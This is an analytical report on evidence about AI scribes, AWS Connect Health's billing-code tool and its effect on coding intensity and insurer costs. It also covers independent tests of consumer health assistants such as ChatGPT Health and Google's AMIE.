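*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac, Turner and colleagues, 2025) reports a two-month trial at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), which began in November 2024. In it, 238 doctors in 14 specialties were randomly assigned to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a scribe called Nabla, or their usual methods. Doctors with Nabla cut their time per note by 9.5% relative to the control group (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%). Those with DAX cut it by 1.7%, which could easily be chance.

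The saving was small in absolute terms. According to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, the Nabla group's time per note fell by 41 seconds, from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds. The control group, which had no scribe, improved by 18 seconds. The 23-second difference adds up to less than eight minutes over 20 patients. These doctors were already spending under five minutes on a note, so AWS's baseline of 10 to 15 minutes looks high, unless it includes other paperwork.

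Doctors used Nabla in only 29.5% of visits and DAX in 33.5%, so the average understates what the tools can do when they are turned on. If all of Nabla's benefit came from the visits where it was used, it saved more than a minute in each. The low usage is also a finding, because the scribes were free for these doctors to use.

Burnout scores improved by about 7% in both scribe groups, even though the DAX group saved almost no time. Perhaps writing a note from a draft is less tiring than writing one from memory, even if it takes as long. But everyone knew who had a scribe, and doctors may have reported less burnout because they had just received a new tool.

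The doctors reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally" with both products. Most were omissions or wrong pronouns, and the researchers recorded one mild safety event. The reports came from the doctors checking the drafts, so they exclude any errors the doctors missed.

The second trial was at the University of Wisconsin, with a scribe made by Abridge. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) describes how 66 clinicians received the tool in three waves, in random order, and those still waiting served as the control group. The time saving was larger, at about 20 minutes of note-writing per eight-hour day after the researchers excluded a few extreme values. After-hours work did not clearly fall. The share of clinicians with high work exhaustion was 56.1% without the scribe and 35.4% with it. Professional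 fulfilment, the other main outcome, did not rise significantly, Consultant360 reported.

Wisconsin's clinicians had to be willing to use the tool and complete the training, and they typically used it for 71% of their notes. This may explain much of the difference from UCLA. Afshar and Baumann also warn that the supplier can change a scribe at any time without notice, so the tool tested in week 15 of a trial may differ from the one tested in week 2.

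Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues (2026) published a third trial, *Comparing ambient scribes*, in May. In it, 160 clinicians tried two products one after the other. One product saved about three minutes a day more than the other, but there was no meaningful difference in "pajama time", the work doctors do at home in the evening. Burnout fell with both products. The trial had no comparison group working without a scribe, so it is better evidence on which product to buy than on whether to buy one.

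Larger but non-randomised research suggests similar savings. MDLinx's *AI scribes hit the ‘modest savings’ chapter* (2026) reports on a study in JAMA of 8,581 clinicians, 1,809 of whom used AI scribes. Those who used them spent about 16 minutes less on documentation per eight-hour shift. Their total time in the EHR fell by only 13.4 minutes, so they may have spent some of the saved time on other EHR tasks. Rebecca Mishuris, one of the researchers, said in Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* that savings of this size are unlikely to fully account for changes in burnout.

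Uncontrolled studies have reported more favorable results. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* found that burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% among 263 clinicians after 30 days, but it had no comparison group. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* pooled the research on scribes and found a confidence interval that ran from a large reduction in time spent to a moderate increase. It rated the certainty of that evidence as low.

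The evidence suggests that a clinician who uses a scribe often could plausibly save 10 to 20 minutes a day. That is worth $99 a month, but it is a much smaller change than AWS's illustration shows. In both trials that compared two products, the results differed between them, so Connect Health could perform better or worse than any of those products.

MDLinx also describes a comparison of note quality in the Annals of Internal Medicine, in which 11 AI scribes and 18 human clinicians wrote notes from recordings of the same standardised visits. The humans did better on every measure, including accuracy, thoroughness and conciseness. They may have taken more care than a doctor does at the end of a long day, but the result supports treating AI notes as drafts.

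### Whether doctors keep checking

AWS requires clinicians to review the drafts. *Regulating the drafting fiction*, a study of official guidance on AI scribes, found that the documents agreed most clearly on the need for checking. Checking does work when people do it. *For the record*, a review of the research, reports that human review cut the rate of clinically significant errors in notes from speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%.

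Checking drafts carefully takes time, however. The same review cites a simulation in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft, about as long as UCLA's doctors spent on a whole note before they had a scribe.

*The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation* (Preston, Habli and colleagues, 2026) argues that doctors are likely to check drafts less closely as they use the software more, because most drafts are good and they come to expect that. They often check from memory after the patient has left, perhaps after seeing three similar patients. Their employer bought the software to save time, which discourages them from spending that time on review. The paper also points out that a model can record a tentative discussion as a definite decision, like the increase in Joan's amlodipine.

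Survey evidence fits this account. The clinicians in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* reported checking 70% of AI-drafted content on average, and those who trusted the tools more checked less. Some may have skipped only the safe parts, since a doctor can reasonably skim "patient is a retired teacher" and read the drug doses carefully. But doctors can't identify risky omissions this way because, as Sorin and Klang (2026) write in *AI Scribe Safety*, "the notes do not show omissions".

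Experience only partly protects doctors from deferring to a wrong AI suggestion. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Checking a note is a different task from reading a mammogram, and the doctor has the advantage of having been present for the conversation.

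This also complicates the trial results, because a doctor who stops checking drafts spends less time on notes. The time saved would look like a success even as the notes got worse. Researchers could separate real time savings from reduced checking by comparing signed notes with recordings of the visits, or by planting known errors in drafts, with safeguards for patients, and counting how many the doctors catch.

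Mistakes that survive review spread because, as Sorin and Klang describe, other clinicians copy from the signed note, summarise it in referrals and enter it into other AI tools. Connect Health is one such tool. If Joan's doctor signs the sentence about taking amlodipine daily, the summary before her next visit can repeat it with a link to his note. AWS's test would then count the sentence as backed by the record.

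## March to May 2026: proposing billing codes

After Joan's doctor signs the note, his clinic has to turn it into a bill. Connect Health's medical coding tool proposes the billing codes, and AWS expects a clinician or professional coder to check them.

### How a visit becomes a bill

A US clinic's claim to an insurer lists the patient's diagnoses as ICD-10 codes and the services the clinic provided as CPT codes. A CPT code may need a modifier, a two-character suffix that adds a detail, for example that the doctor performed a separate procedure on the day of the visit.

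The visit itself has a CPT code, from 99211 to 99215 for established patients and from 99202 to 99205 for new ones. Each code represents a level, and a higher level pays more. Since 2021 the level has depended on the doctor's total time that day or the complexity of her decisions. Coders judge complexity by the patient's problems, the data the doctor reviewed and the risk of the treatment, and two of these three have to reach a level for the clinic to bill it.

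Each CPT code also needs a diagnosis that justifies it, a rule known as medical necessity. Suppose Joan's doctor adds her dizziness to the draft note, and the clinic records an electrocardiogram (ECG) to check her heart rhythm. The claim could look like this:

| Code | Type | Meaning | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| I10 | ICD-10 | High blood pressure with no known cause | Reading of 152/94 |
| R51.9 | ICD-10 | Headache, unspecified | Headaches most evenings |
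| R42 | ICD-10 | Dizziness | Dizzy when she stands up |
| 93000 | CPT | ECG | The dizziness (R42) |
| 99214 | CPT | Level 4 visit | Uncontrolled blood pressure and a decision about a prescription drug |

The original draft left out the dizziness, which was the clinic's best justification for the ECG. If the claim linked the test only to the headaches, the insurer could refuse to pay for it.

The visit level depends heavily on the note's wording. If the note records that the doctor considered raising Joan's amlodipine and decided to wait for her home readings, a coder can count that as managing a prescription drug, which supports 99214. If the note contains only "check blood pressure at home", the same visit looks like 99213. Joan gets the same care either way, but the insurer pays more for 99214. A spokesperson for Cigna, a large insurer, told STAT (2026) that one level makes an average difference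 of $50 there.

The codes in AWS's example of a patient with high blood pressure and headaches are debatable. Her reading is 140/90, and the doctor starts her on lisinopril. The tool returns I10, R51.9 and 99213. But the note says "tension headache", which has its own ICD-10 codes, and a new prescription for uncontrolled blood pressure would usually support 99214, which pays more than 99213. The example is not a test result, but it shows that plausible codes can be wrong, including in the insurer's favour.

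### What the tool produces

The tool can run automatically after a recorded visit, delivering codes about 30 seconds after the note. It can also use a note the doctor typed. Each code comes with links to the lines of the note that best support it and a confidence score from 0 to 1. The score reflects whether the diagnosis justifies the procedure, whether the treatment fits the diagnosis, and how specific the code is. AWS hasn't published how reliable the scores are. A clinic that wanted to check only codes scoring below 0.9 would need to know how often the rest are wrong.

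When a doctor edits a note, her software can send the new text back to the tool and get new codes. In AWS's example, the doctor adds dizziness to the note and the tool adds the code R42. AWS writes that the codes "always reflect what the clinician approved", but this is true only if the software company builds that step. The links lead to the note, not the conversation, so following them won't help anyone find a mistake in the note itself.

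Most research on automated coding deals with one type of code at a time. AWS trained its model on ICD-10 codes, CPT codes and modifiers together because insurers judge them together. An insurer can reject a claim that pairs a code for an ECG with a code for a headache, even if each code is correct.

Customers can also adapt the model by supplying a list of target codes or samples of their past coding. This makes sense because a children's clinic and a clinic for older people bill for different things. But if a clinic has been overbilling, using its past coding as samples would teach the tool to overbill too.

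The tool was still in preview in November 2026, although AWS had made it easier to get. Earlier in the year it was in "gated preview", and customers had to ask their AWS account manager for access. On the November product page, AWS calls it a "public preview". According to the AWS FAQs from July, it focuses on outpatient primary care, with other specialties to follow "very soon". One Medical planned to start using it in 2026, and Veradigm, an EHR company, intended to add it. AWS says the tool reduces claim denials but gives no figures.

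### AWS's two tests

AWS reports its results as precision, recall and F1. Suppose the tool proposes four codes for Joan's visit, and three of them match the five in the table above. Precision is the share of proposed codes that are right, so it is 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75. Recall is the share of the right codes that the tool found, so it is 3 ÷ 5 = 0.60. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 0.67

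F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. A tool that proposed every billing code would have perfect recall, but its precision and F1 would be close to zero.

AWS ran one test on 3,000 of its own primary care notes and another on 120 notes from ACI-Bench, a public dataset. The second test covered only ICD-10 codes and included a general language model for comparison.

| Test | Precision | Recall | F1 |
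|---|---|---|---|
| AWS's notes, ICD-10 codes | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| AWS's notes, CPT codes | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| ACI-Bench, Connect Health | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| ACI-Bench, general model with a simple prompt | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| ACI-Bench, general model told to reason step by step | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.52 |

On ACI-Bench, Connect Health outperformed the reasoning model only in precision. For every 100 correct codes, Connect Health would find 61 and add about 15 wrong ones, while the reasoning model would find 64 and add about 81 wrong ones. A coder would much rather check the shorter list, but it would be missing 39 correct codes. AWS didn't name the reasoning model, so it's unclear whether a newer one would match Connect Health's precision.

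Connect Health's F1 for ICD-10 codes fell from 0.89 on AWS's notes to 0.69 on the public ones. Chance is unlikely to explain so large a drop, even with only 120 notes. The most likely reason is that AWS's test notes resemble its training notes, with similar patients and billing habits. AWS hasn't said whether the test notes came from clinics that were absent from the training data. The two sets of correct answers may also follow different rules. A clinic's billers may list only the diagnoses that affect payment, whereas someone labelling notes for research may list every condition mentioned. A model trained on billers' codes would then propose too few, which would fit the high precision and low recall AWS found. A new customer should probably expect an F1 between 0.69 and 0.89 until it has tested the tool on its own notes.

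The higher score also measures agreement with past bills, which may be wrong. If the billers habitually chose 99213 for visits that should have been coded 99214, a model that corrected them would score lower than one that copied them. The same applies if they habitually billed too much. A better test would have several independent coders agree on the right codes without seeing the original claim.

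F1 also counts every code equally, although a wrong visit level changes the payment and a vague headache code usually doesn't. AWS hasn't published how often the tool gets the level right, or whether its mistakes tend to be too high or too low. If the tool chose a level one too high in 90 of 1,000 visits, insurers would overpay by $4,500, based on Cigna's average difference of $50 per visit. If half of those 90 errors were one level too low instead, the clinic's income would barely change.

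### Risk adjustment and "recapture"

Some diagnoses raise payment even though they are not billed as services. In Medicare Advantage, the part of Medicare that private insurers run, the government pays each plan a fixed base rate per member, and more for members who are likely to cost more. It groups serious diagnoses into hierarchical condition categories (HCCs), each with a weight. It combines a member's weights with facts such as age and sex to calculate a risk score, then multiplies the base rate by that score to set the payment.

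Joan was born in 1958, so she is old enough for Medicare. Suppose her Medicare Advantage plan has a base rate of $1,000 a month, and her risk score is 0.90 before counting her chronic kidney disease, which is in a category that adds 0.13. With the diagnosis on record, the plan gets $1,030 a month instead of $900, or $1,560 more a year. If her clinic's contract gives it a share of the plan's payment, the clinic gets more money too.

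Clinicians have to record the diagnosis again every year. If nobody records Joan's kidney diagnosis in 2026, the plan loses the extra money the following year, even though her kidneys are no better. Recording such a diagnosis again is called "recapture". Connect Health's pre-visit summary lists earlier diagnoses that carry HCC weight and are due for recapture. It gives the date each was last assessed and prompts the clinician to confirm whether the patient still has the condition. AWS says this helps clinics "capture appropriate revenue".

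The prompt can help Joan because kidney disease affects which drugs are safe for her, and her doctor might otherwise forget it in a visit about headaches. It can also make the bill more accurate. Under ICD-10's rules, coders presume that high blood pressure and kidney disease are related when a patient has both, so her code would change from I10 to one in the I12 group.

If the old diagnosis was a mistake, the prompt gives the doctor a chance to delete it, but a busy doctor may just click yes. This part of the summary also looks only for diagnoses that increase payment, so it would not remind the doctor about a condition with no HCC weight.

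Federal auditors check samples of these diagnoses against patients' charts, and a plan may have to repay money when the chart doesn't support them. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* cites two cases that didn't involve Amazon. The health care company Kaiser Permanente agreed to pay $556 million to resolve Justice Department allegations of fraudulent coding, and a Senate staff report described software that helped to "manufacture" diagnoses for higher Medicare Advantage payments.

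### Do these tools raise spending?

"Coding intensity" is the tendency to bill for more complex visits and sicker patients. Software makers say their tools correct years of under-documentation, according to LaPointe (2026), in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*. The American Hospital Association, in its *Fact Sheet* (2026), calls the claims against AI "unsubstantiated" and points to ageing patients and hospitals' legal duty to code properly. Insurers answer that they are paying more for the same care. Nearly 70% of health plans in a PwC survey put providers' AI documentation and coding tools among the top three causes of rising costs, according to Olsen (2026), in *Health plans say AI is pushing healthcare costs higher*.

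Both sides could be right. Joan's visit may qualify for 99214, and her insurer still pays more than it would have with a less detailed note. Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI* (2026), which reports on a workshop of insurers, providers and technology companies, argues that more intensive coding would raise spending even if every code were accurate. One insurer at the workshop said costs would "explode" unless prices came down.

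The best study of ordinary visits found a small effect on billing. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* followed 1,565 physicians, 698 of whom adopted an AI scribe, and compared how the two groups' billing changed. It measured billing in relative value units (RVUs), which Medicare uses to set fees. Adopters billed 1.81 more RVUs a week (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 2.75) and had 0.80 more visits. Physician work is worth 1.3 RVUs for a level 3 visit and 1.92 for a level 4 visit. If the study counted only that work, the extra visits would explain more than half of the increase. Billing per visit rose by only 0.04 RVUs, or 2% to 3%.

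At Medicare's rate of about $33 per unit, 1.81 RVUs a week comes to roughly $3,000 a year for each physician. STAT reports that Suki, which sells an AI scribe, says its tools can bring in $1,688 per user per month, or about $20,000 a year. Private insurers pay more than Medicare, which may explain part of the difference, but vendors also have a reason to publicise their best customers.

Insurers didn't deny adopters' claims any more often, which is mildly reassuring. But the codes could still have been wrong, because an insurer that doubts a visit was level 4 may pay for level 3 instead of denying the claim.

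Trilliant Health found larger changes, but they are harder to attribute to AI. At six health systems that had adopted AI scribes, the share of established patients' visits billed at level 4 or 5 rose by 7 to 12 percentage points between 2018 and 2024. Most of that period came before scribes were common, the rules changed partway through, and the study had no comparison group. Trilliant Health's earlier research found that the share of visits billed at level 4 across physician offices in general rose from 38.5% to 45.0% between 2018 and 2023, so much of the increase at the six systems might have happened without scribes.

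Trilliant Health concludes that better documentation is the likely cause, and that fraud would require a conspiracy across unrelated organisations. The second argument is weak, because if vendors compete by promising revenue, many clinics could end up with tools that favour higher codes without anyone conspiring. *Policy brief*, published in npj Digital Medicine, describes a shift in vendors' marketing from saving doctors' time to raising revenue. Digital Health Insights noted that clinicians using one AI scribe at Riverside Health in Virginia recorded 14% more risk-adjustment diagnoses per visit, but only a review of the charts could show how many of those diagnoses were real.

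The insurers' strongest evidence comes from hospital stays, which Connect Health's coding tool doesn't cover. Hospitals usually get a fixed payment per stay, and a secondary diagnosis can move the stay into a better-paid tier. *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026) analysed Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurers' claims for anaemia caused by bleeding in maternity patients. In hospitals where this diagnosis had grown by more than 30%, the share of maternity stays with it rose from 4.0% to 12.3% between spring 2022 and early 2025, while the share with blood transfusions rose only from 0.8% to 1.2%.

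These hospitals started well below the others, where the share went from 7.9% to 8.2%, so some were probably catching up. But they finished well above the others, which catching up doesn't explain. The transfusion rate is a poor check, because doctors often treat milder anaemia with iron. RACmonitor's *Insight into a Payer's Perspective*, a rebuttal from coding specialists, says the insurers misunderstand the rules for reporting secondary diagnoses. An audit at one hospital system is more damaging to the hospitals, since fewer than 20% of the maternity cases met the clinical criteria for the diagnosis. But an insurer ran that audit and picked a system with unusually fast growth. The study also didn't establish which hospitals used AI.

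In September 2026 the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association estimated that more complex hospital coding added $942 million in costs over 2024 and 2025, compared with 2023. *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs* (Niasse, 2026) reports that the association's member companies cover more than 100 million people, so the added cost is less than $5 per person per year. The article's headline attributes the whole increase to AI tools, which is more than the study supports. The association's Luke Chalker told CNBC that "multiple factors" contribute to coding intensity and that AI tools are "playing a role", according to Bot Mutiny's *BCBSA* (2026).

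AI documentation probably raises bills somewhat. It is unknown how much of the increase is overbilling, or how Connect Health itself affects bills. A model that reproduced past billing would leave visit levels about the same, unless the AI-written notes contained more to bill for. One Medical could publish its visit levels before and after it adopts the tool. A nationwide study led by the UMN School of Public Health may eventually give a better estimate for AI scribes in general.

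### How insurers have responded

Insurers have acted without better evidence. On 1 October 2025 Cigna began automatically reducing many mid- and high-level visit claims by one level unless the documentation clearly supported the higher code, according to Digital Health Insights. Other insurers compare each doctor's billing levels with those of colleagues with similar patients. Providers object that these policies punish honest billing, and the Peterson Health Technology Institute reports that several insurers have paused, delayed or withdrawn them. Legislators in Missouri and Indiana introduced bills in 2026 to restrict using AI to lower codes.

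Automatic cuts could hurt clinics that never bought an AI tool. A small rural practice with brief, handwritten notes may be less able to prove that a visit was complex, and could lose $50 on a correct claim because other clinics' claims went up. Workshop participants generally preferred to adjust prices instead, for example by paying less for level 4 and 5 visits at practices whose coding suddenly becomes more intensive. That would target the clinics whose billing had changed, though it would also penalise a practice that had just begun to bill correctly.

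### Who is liable for a wrong code

The provider that submits the claim is responsible for it, no matter who or what chose the code. A provider that overbills by honest mistake normally has to pay the money back. Under the False Claims Act, which covers claims on federal programmes such as Medicare, a provider that knowingly overbills can owe three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so a clinic that never checks the tool's codes can't safely blame the software. *Your AI scribe is saving you time* (Shryock, 2026) warns that the doctor is also at legal risk, because her signature is on the note.

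AWS could also be liable, because the Act covers anyone who knowingly causes another party to submit a false claim. This would be hard to prove if AWS had told customers to review every code, but easier if AWS knew that the tool consistently chose levels that were too high and kept selling it unchanged.

The tool's records could help either the clinic or an auditor. GAO, the US Congress's watchdog, notes that some AI tools don't keep recordings or transcripts, which makes independent checks harder. Connect Health gives the customer a transcript of each recorded visit, so a clinic that keeps it can show an auditor that Joan's doctor discussed her medicine. But if the tool gave a code a confidence score of 0.3 and the clinic billed it without checking, the tool's records would make it much harder for the clinic to argue that it had made an honest mistake.

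## 2026: independent studies of health assistants and the rules that apply to them

Nobody outside Amazon appears to have published a test of Health AI. The best-known test of a rival assistant examined ChatGPT Health in January, two months before Amazon opened Health AI to the public. According to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*, the researchers plan to examine other consumer tools, which could include Amazon's.

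Until then, readers can only judge Health AI from studies of other assistants. These studies can't show how often Health AI makes mistakes, because Amazon hasn't named its models. But they show where conversations between patients and AI go wrong, and readers can consider whether Amazon's medical records and clinicians would help at those points.

The evidence is limited. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, included only four studies, all of which tested fixed-rule tools rather than language models.

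### The Oxford study

Researchers at the University of Oxford tested whether language models help ordinary people decide what to do about a medical problem (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*). They gave each of 1,298 UK adults one or two of ten invented scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance.

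The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three models or to a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and most used a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Everyone then chose a level of care and listed the conditions they had considered. Each group gave 600 answers.

The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models:

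| Model | Named a relevant condition, given the full scenario | Named one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right level of care, given the full scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants who used the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming one. Model users were no better than the control group at choosing the level of care, and participants overall chose correctly 43% of the time.

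The models' knowledge therefore got lost in two places. They named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when given the whole scenario but only about 69% of the time in conversation, largely because people left out information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and users added more symptoms later in only seven of those 16.

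The bigger loss came afterwards, when participants had to pick out the right suggestion. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions participants finally listed, 38.7% were correct, which is little better than picking from the models' suggestions at random.

Small differences in wording could also change the model's advice. When two users sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of a brain bleed, one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

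Poor communication explains fewer of the mistakes in choosing a level of care, because a model can identify a patient's likely condition and still misjudge how quickly she needs help. The models alone chose the right level only 56.3% of the time, so about three-quarters of the wrong choices would have remained even if every participant had described the scenario perfectly and followed the advice.

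The study is also relevant to Amazon's own safety testing, which relied heavily on synthetic conversations. When Bean and colleagues replaced the human participants with a language model playing the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the real people did. The simulated patients' scores also did not reliably predict which scenarios real people would find hard. Amazon's synthetic patients may be more realistic, but its results need the same comparison with real users before they can show how well the public will do with the assistant.

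The participants weren't ill and were reading from a script. Real patients know their own symptoms better, though they may also be frightened or in pain. The models are also old, since the experiment ran from August to October 2024. OpenAI argues that it has since fixed some of the problems, according to OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026). Newer models may well ask better questions, but Bean and colleagues warn that higher test scores might not help real users.

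### ChatGPT Health's missed emergencies

Doctors and researchers at Mount Sinai in New York tested the triage advice of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's rival to Health AI, within days of its launch on 7 January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) involved no patients. The researchers wrote 30 cases, each in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that also included findings such as lab results. They varied the patient's race and sex, whether a friend or relative had played the problem down, and whether the patient had trouble getting care, which produced 960 prompts in total.

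ChatGPT Health had to pick one of four answers: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. In the half of the cases that had a single right answer, it was more accurate when that answer was to see a doctor within weeks (93%) or within 24 to 48 hours (77%) than when it was to stay at home (35%) or go to the emergency department (48%).

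Most of the press coverage concerned the 52% of emergencies that ChatGPT Health rated as less urgent. One example is Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026), a headline that is too broad. The figure represents 33 of 64 responses, all from variants of two illnesses. Asthma attacks accounted for 28 of the 33 misses, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, accounted for the other five.

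In a supplementary test, ChatGPT Health never underestimated the urgency in 128 responses about stroke, meningitis, a severe allergic reaction and a tear in the body's main artery. Adding these to the 64 lowers the miss rate to 17%. That isn't the rate for real users either, because it depends on which emergencies the researchers chose. Girish Nadkarni, the study's senior author, told OPB that ChatGPT got textbook emergencies right but often misjudged more complicated cases in which time mattered.

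ChatGPT Health also sent 65% of the home-care cases to a doctor, though none to an emergency department. Recommending too much care is safer than recommending too little, but Amazon would profit if its assistant made the same mistake.

When a friend or relative had played down the symptoms or raised a false alarm, the advice changed more often in borderline cases, in 13.3% of responses compared with 3.3%. Most of the changed answers were still medically acceptable. Race and sex made no clear difference, but the study was too small to rule out an effect.

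ChatGPT Health is supposed to show a banner with a crisis line when a patient has suicidal thoughts, but the banner appeared in only four of 14 versions of such cases. For one patient who had a method in mind, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the prompt contained only symptoms and in none when the researchers added normal blood test results.

### OpenAI's objection

OpenAI replied that the study didn't reflect how people actually use ChatGPT. The objection has some merit, since the researchers made the assistant choose a letter and didn't let it ask questions first.

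Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, investigated how much this mattered. They gave the Mount Sinai cases to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, though not to ChatGPT Health itself. They changed the wording of the case, the form of the answer, or both. On the four emergency cases, the share of answers rated below "emergency department now" varied widely:

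| Case and answer | Rated below emergency |
|---|---|
| Original prompt, answered with a letter | 17% |
| Patient's own style, answered with a letter | 21% |
| Patient's own style, answered in ordinary prose | 50% |

The prose answers scored worst, but the scoring often understated how sensible they were. For the patient with symptoms of ketoacidosis, the models typically advised checking glucose and ketones immediately, being seen that day, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't measure them. The models that scored the answers generally classed this advice as "within 24 to 48 hours". A doctor who reviewed a sample of the answers rated 20 of 23 as safe.

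So the 52% figure is a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health would fail in ordinary use, but ordinary use may still be unsafe. In the replication, 60% of the prose answers depended on something the patient still had to check or report. A good nurse's advice would also depend on those details, but she would stay on the line until she had them. The Oxford participants often failed to provide information or act on good advice, and a patient who reads "go to hospital if your ketones are high" may close the app without checking them.

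One asthma case, which described symptoms but gave no measurements, mostly got a rating below emergency regardless of format. The reviewing doctor doubted that it was necessarily an emergency, because the patient could still speak in full sentences. The Mount Sinai doctors thought no experienced clinician would delay care for the cases ChatGPT Health missed. Disagreements like this make Amazon's "clinician-level" standard even harder to interpret.

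Newer models still miss urgent cases, at least in lung and breathing problems. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports that advice wasn't urgent enough in 8% of ChatGPT-5.5's high-risk responses, 16% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's and 22% of Grok 4.1's, based on 50 such responses from each model.

### AMIE with real patients

Google has tested its medical chatbot, AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), on patients with real appointments. The study appeared in The Lancet in October 2026, according to Google's announcement, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026). An earlier version, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), describes the methods in detail.

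The patients had booked urgent visits at a primary care clinic in Boston between April and November 2025. Up to five days before the visit, each had a typed conversation with AMIE, which asked about the problem and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. A second doctor watched every conversation live through screen sharing and could stop it. The patient's own doctor received the transcript and a summary. Of the 114 patients who started, 100 finished the conversation, and 98 of those attended the visit.

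The supervising doctors never had to stop any of the 100 conversations on safety grounds, but with so small a sample, the true rate of such stops could still be as high as about 3%. The study excluded mental health problems and known pregnancies. Clinic staff had also already screened out anyone who needed emergency care, so the study couldn't show whether AMIE would recognise a heart attack.

Brodeur and colleagues count three cases in which the supervising doctors stepped in without stopping the chat, while Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that doctors corrected or added to as many as six chats. In one of the three cases, the doctor asked more questions to rule out a possible emergency. In another, the doctor clarified when the patient should seek emergency care. Both involved triage, which an assistant without a live supervisor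 would have had to handle alone.

AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final one for 88 of the 98 patients, and its first choice was right for 55. Doctors compared its diagnoses and plans with those of the patients' own doctors, without being told which were which. They rated the two sets about equally good overall, but found the human doctors' plans more practical and cheaper.

One weakness of this comparison is that many of the patients' doctors had read AMIE's list before the visit, so their diagnoses weren't independent of it. For 52 patients, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, so it usually rested on a clinician's judgement. If AMIE suggested a strained muscle and the doctor agreed, the study would count AMIE as right even if both were wrong.

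Doctors read the material and filled in the survey for 44 visits, and found the material helpful in preparing for 33 of them. But the study, which Google's parent company paid for, had no comparison group, so it can't show whether patients got better care than they would have with a paper questionnaire or no preparation. A larger randomised trial with Included Health, a US health care provider, could answer that question. Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* describes the plan, but Google doesn't appear to have published results.

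### How old the models are

Developers replace models faster than researchers can publish tests of them:

| Study | Models | Time of test | Who used them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bean and colleagues | GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ | August to October 2024 | Members of the public, with invented cases |
| Brodeur and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Gemini 2.5 Flash | April to November 2025 | Real patients, with a doctor watching |
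| Ramaswamy and colleagues | ChatGPT Health, running on GPT-5 mini | January 2026 | Researchers |
| Fraile Navarro and colleagues | GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2026 | Researchers |

By December 2026 the models in the Oxford study were more than two years old, and Health AI probably runs on a better one. The models' age matters less for the failures that came from users, because people still leave out symptoms and still have to decide what to do with the answer.

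### Would records and a clinician on call help?

Access to records should help with some of what users leave out. If Health AI can see that a user has type 1 diabetes, it matters less whether she mentions it when she complains of thirst and nausea. But a headache that began ten minutes ago won't be in her records, so the assistant has to ask about new symptoms.

Doctors also get most of their information by asking questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new patients at an outpatient clinic. For 66 of them, the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and taking the history matched the one they finally accepted.

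The Mount Sinai results are mixed on whether more data improves triage. Adding lab results and other findings raised ChatGPT Health's overall accuracy from 54.6% to 77.9%, mostly because it stopped sending people with minor problems to a doctor. The added data didn't help with emergencies. ChatGPT Health never underestimated ketoacidosis when it had only the symptoms, but it did so in five of 16 responses when it also had the lab results, and it called some of those results "reassuring". In the asthma case, it pointed out a warning sign in the patient's blood gases and then explained it away.

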